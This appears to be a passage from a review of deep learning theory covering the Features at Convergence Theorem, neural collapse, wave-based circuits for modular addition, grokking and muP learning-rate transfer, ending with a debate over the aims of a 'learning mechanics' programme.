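Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived a relation that must hold wherever training with weight decay converges. Let hᵢ be the input to a layer on example i, and gᵢ the gradient of the loss on that example with respect to the layer's output Whᵢ. At a critical point, the gradient with respect to W is zero:

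λW + (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ = 0.

Multiplying by Wᵀ from the left gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (Wᵀgᵢ)hᵢᵀ.

By the chain rule, Wᵀgᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input. The relation holds for any layer of any network that uses W only to multiply activations.

The theorem restates the condition for a critical point, so it also holds at poor critical points and does not determine which one training reaches. It also provides little information about earlier stages of training. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the correlation between its two sides was low for most of the run, then rose sharply towards 1. At convergence, on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, the theorem generally matched the weights better than the ansatz did.

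Boix-Adsera and colleagues also built a case where the two disagree. The target is

y = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄,

and all but about 1 in 100,000 inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0). The rest have random coordinates of 0, 1 or 2. M averages over the data, so it mainly reflects the common input, where the output responds only to x₁ and x₂. The weights mainly reflect x₃x₄, because this term is 50 times as large and needs larger weights. After a million steps of Adam on a ten-neuron network with quadratic activations, the theorem's matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with WᵀW. For M it was below 0.068. They proved that suitable settings can push this similarity below any positive level, whatever the power s.

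On less contrived data, the two matrices often agree. For one family of kernel methods, both are sums of the same terms over pairs of training examples, but weighted by different measures of the examples' similarity. On modular addition, the two measures were almost proportional.

Either matrix can also improve a kernel method. Recursive feature machines fit a kernel predictor, use either matrix to reweight the inputs, and repeat. In a comparison on 120 tabular data sets, average accuracy was 83.7% with a fixed kernel, 85.1% with the ansatz's matrix, and 85.2% with the theorem's matrix.

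Both relations describe an already trained network. The layer-by-layer procedure of Dandi and colleagues instead computes features from the data and labels alone, and these features aligned with those from early in gradient descent training.

### What one matrix leaves out

WᵀW is a sum over neurons, so it does not show which directions occur together in the same neuron. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) show in *Revenge of Monosemanticity* that this can matter. Their inputs fall into 25 clusters, and in each cluster the label depends on a different direction. In the networks they trained, 78% of active neurons with GELU and 16% with ReLU had weights almost entirely along one cluster's mean and the direction its label depends on. Practically none did after they randomised the weight directions. Many of these neurons responded mainly to inputs from their own cluster.

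A recursive feature machine, which uses one matrix for all clusters, did about as well as the networks when there were one or two clusters, but lost most of its advantage over a fixed kernel as the number of clusters grew. In a simplified setting, Abedsoltan and colleagues proved that a network can learn such targets from a number of examples polynomial in the number of clusters, while methods with one global low-dimensional representation need a number that grows faster than any polynomial.

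### Neural collapse

Simon and colleagues describe a pattern that Papyan and colleagues found in classifiers in 2020. At the end of training, the last hidden layer's activations for each class often cluster tightly around their mean, and the class means form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. Researchers call this neural collapse.

Measured from their common mean, the C class means have equal length, and the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1), or about −0.11 for ten classes. No other arrangement of directions makes the smallest angle between two means as large as this one, called a simplex. The squared length of the sum of C unit vectors is C plus the cosines of all C(C − 1) ordered pairs. Since this cannot be negative, the average cosine, and therefore the largest, is at least −1/(C − 1). Later theory explains the simplex as the arrangement that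 minimises the cross-entropy loss with a little weight decay.

This prediction is precise but reveals little of what the network has learned about its inputs. A fully collapsed network represents cats as equally far from dogs and trucks. In earlier layers, the classes separate gradually, often in a regular way from layer to layer. Simon and colleagues cite a model that reproduces this pattern qualitatively, but the model is not derived from first principles.

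### Why networks add with waves

The prediction for modular addition (a + b modulo a prime p) is much more detailed. Nanda and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer solves this task with cosine waves, and two-layer networks do too.

A neuron with a quadratic activation shows how this works. Suppose its weights on a, b and the possible answer c are

cos(2πka/p + φ), cos(2πkb/p + ψ) and cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ),

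where k is the frequency. The neuron squares the sum of the first two and multiplies the result by the third. Averaging over random phases φ and ψ cancels every term except

½cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is largest when c is the correct answer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the same weights also work for ReLU neurons if the network is wide enough.

Weights that are not waves can also fit the data, but Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that waves give the widest margin. Their proof covers a quadratic network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons and all p² pairs as training data. In every solution with the widest margin, each neuron uses a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

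1. The margin is the smallest lead of the correct answer over a wrong one, so it cannot exceed the average lead.
2. The average lead is a sum over neurons, so the best neurons can be found one at a time. For a fixed weight length, they are waves of a single frequency.
3. A suitable combination of these neurons gives the correct answer the same lead over every wrong one. Its margin therefore equals the largest possible average.

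A calculation for p = 97 shows why the solution needs every frequency. With one frequency, the output for the correct answer exceeds the highest output for a wrong answer by only 1 − cos(2π/97), or about 0.002 of the wave's amplitude. With an equal mixture of all 48 frequencies, it exceeds the output for every wrong answer by 1.01. The mixture fits within the same limit as a single frequency, because the proof limits the sum of the neurons' cubed lengths and a neuron's output also grows with the cube of its length.

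*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theorem to sums of more than two numbers. Each additional number quadruples the sufficient width. For four numbers modulo 47, this width is 2,944, and a trained network of that width learned all the frequencies.

The theorem describes the best solution in the limit where weight decay tends to zero, but gradient descent may not find that solution, as the example with two ReLU neurons in the previous section shows. In Morwani and colleagues' experiments, a quadratic network with a penalty matched to the cubed lengths did approach the predicted margin. The theorem does not explain why networks succeed on unseen pairs, and neither does Kunin and colleagues' account of the same task.

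### A late change of bias

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the pairs modulo 97. The network fitted all of these pairs within a million steps, but its accuracy on the unseen pairs was still close to random guessing. After about ten times as many steps, that accuracy jumped to 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

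They proved that large initial weights and a little weight decay can cause such a jump in homogeneous networks with smooth activations. The weights start at a large scale α, with the network's output at zero. Training is then lazy, so the network fits the data as a kernel classifier. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the weights like αe^(−λt) but hardly changes their direction, and the network stays a kernel classifier while they remain large. At about

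t = (log α)/λ

they are no longer large, and the lazy approximation breaks down. Soon afterwards, the network satisfies the KKT conditions for the widest margin. For large α, the change is short compared with the wait before it.

The experiment fits this account. With a step size of 0.002 and a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, decay alone shrinks the weights by a factor of e every 5 million steps, which is about the length of the delay. The jump came later with larger initial weights and earlier with stronger weight decay, until the decay became too strong for the network to fit the data. Without weight decay, the network still generalised in the end, but gradually.

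The late change helps on some data and hurts on other data, as Lyu and colleagues show with diagonal linear networks. If only three inputs matter, the early kernel solution generalises badly and the later sparse one generalises well. If the data have a wide ordinary margin, test accuracy starts out perfect and later drops, an effect they call misgrokking.

Together, the two theorems suggest a full explanation of grokking on modular addition, in which a kernel phase is followed by a move to the waves that maximise the margin, but they do not combine into a proof. Lyu and colleagues prove convergence only to the KKT conditions, which need not maximise the margin, while Morwani and colleagues need all the pairs and a different norm. Late generalisation also has other causes. The single-index neurons of an earlier section generalise late when they have barely enough data, and Boix-Adsera and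 colleagues observed grokking on modular addition in recursive feature machines, which have no neurons to train.

### Carrying learning rates from small models to large ones

The main practical product of infinite-width theory is muP (maximal update parameterisation), a scaling rule that extends the mean-field scaling of two-layer networks to deep ones. Simon and colleagues explain that every way of scaling the initial weights and step sizes leads to one of two limits as width grows, provided training stays stable and non-trivial. The features stay frozen in one limit, as in the lazy regime, and change in the other, which is the limit muP gives.

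For hidden layers trained with Adam, muP divides the step size by the width d. Adam moves each weight by roughly the step size η, however large the gradient is. A hidden neuron sums over d inputs, and the changes in its weights tend to line up with those inputs, so one step changes the sum by about ηd. Dividing η by d keeps this change the same at every width. Going from width 256 to width 8,192 therefore means dividing the step size by 32.

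*Tensor Programs V* (2022) used this to tune large models with less compute, by finding the best base step size on a narrow model and then applying it to a wide one. For transformers trained on Wikipedia text, the best step size fell as width increased under the standard scaling but stayed nearly constant under muP.

The theory does not fully explain this success, because it describes the limit of infinite width, while the method depends on how quickly the best step size settles at ordinary widths. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof of transfer across widths dates from 2026 and covers only linear networks.

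In long training runs, muP may not be the main reason that transfer works. The optimiser AdamW multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, so dividing η by 32 also makes weight decay 32 times slower. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that transfer in LLaMA models worked well only when the decay did not depend on η. For most of training, this independent decay, not muP, kept feature learning similar across widths. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise notes that muP mainly helps early in training. Longer runs also need smaller peak step sizes, and *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) adds a separate rule for this.

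### What a theory should aim for

Simon and colleagues prefer average-case predictions to worst-case bounds. This preference is part of a programme they call "learning mechanics", which aims to predict aggregate quantities as statistical mechanics does for gases. Their best evidence is a set of simple regularities in networks that nobody can solve exactly. The test loss of language models follows power laws in model size, data and compute, the sharpness settles near 2/η, and muP keeps the best step size stable across widths. Worst-case bounds have had no comparable success with large networks.

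The neural feature ansatz shows the appeal and the risk of this approach. It was useful before anyone could derive it, but finding where it fails took theorems and constructed examples. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory will break down in some small or handcrafted cases, and want these limits stated explicitly.

They also expect theory to support mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space and that only a few features matter for any one input. A theory of training could establish when these assumptions hold. Induction heads and the waves in modular addition are the best examples so far of the two fields working together. Interpretability researchers found them in trained models, and theorists then proved that training or margin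 maximisation produces them in simplified settings.

Critics point out that these explanations came after the discoveries and concern models far simpler than frontier language models. Even muP, the strongest practical success, hardly needs the full theory, since the short calculation above gives its central rule. Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little role in everyday practice, that understanding large language models will take a long time, and that no theory can yet predict power-law exponents across realistic settings. They reply that theories of single components are already useful, citing methods based on the tangent kernel that trace a model's outputs back to its training data.

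The critics also argue that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of training. The same network can fit both real and random labels, so the training procedure alone cannot explain why it generalises. Different image-generating architectures trained on the same data can also produce nearly identical images from the same noise, which suggests that the data matter more than the architecture. Abedsoltan and colleagues' results on clustered inputs show that theorems about a single Gaussian can miss effects of the data's structure.

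Simon and colleagues say that both theories are necessary. The evidence supports them, because data alone cannot explain why lazy networks did so much worse than standard ones on the same photographs. But the theory of data is much less developed. Researchers know that word frequencies follow a power law and that images have structure at many scales, but Simon and colleagues list a theory that can capture such natural data as an open problem.
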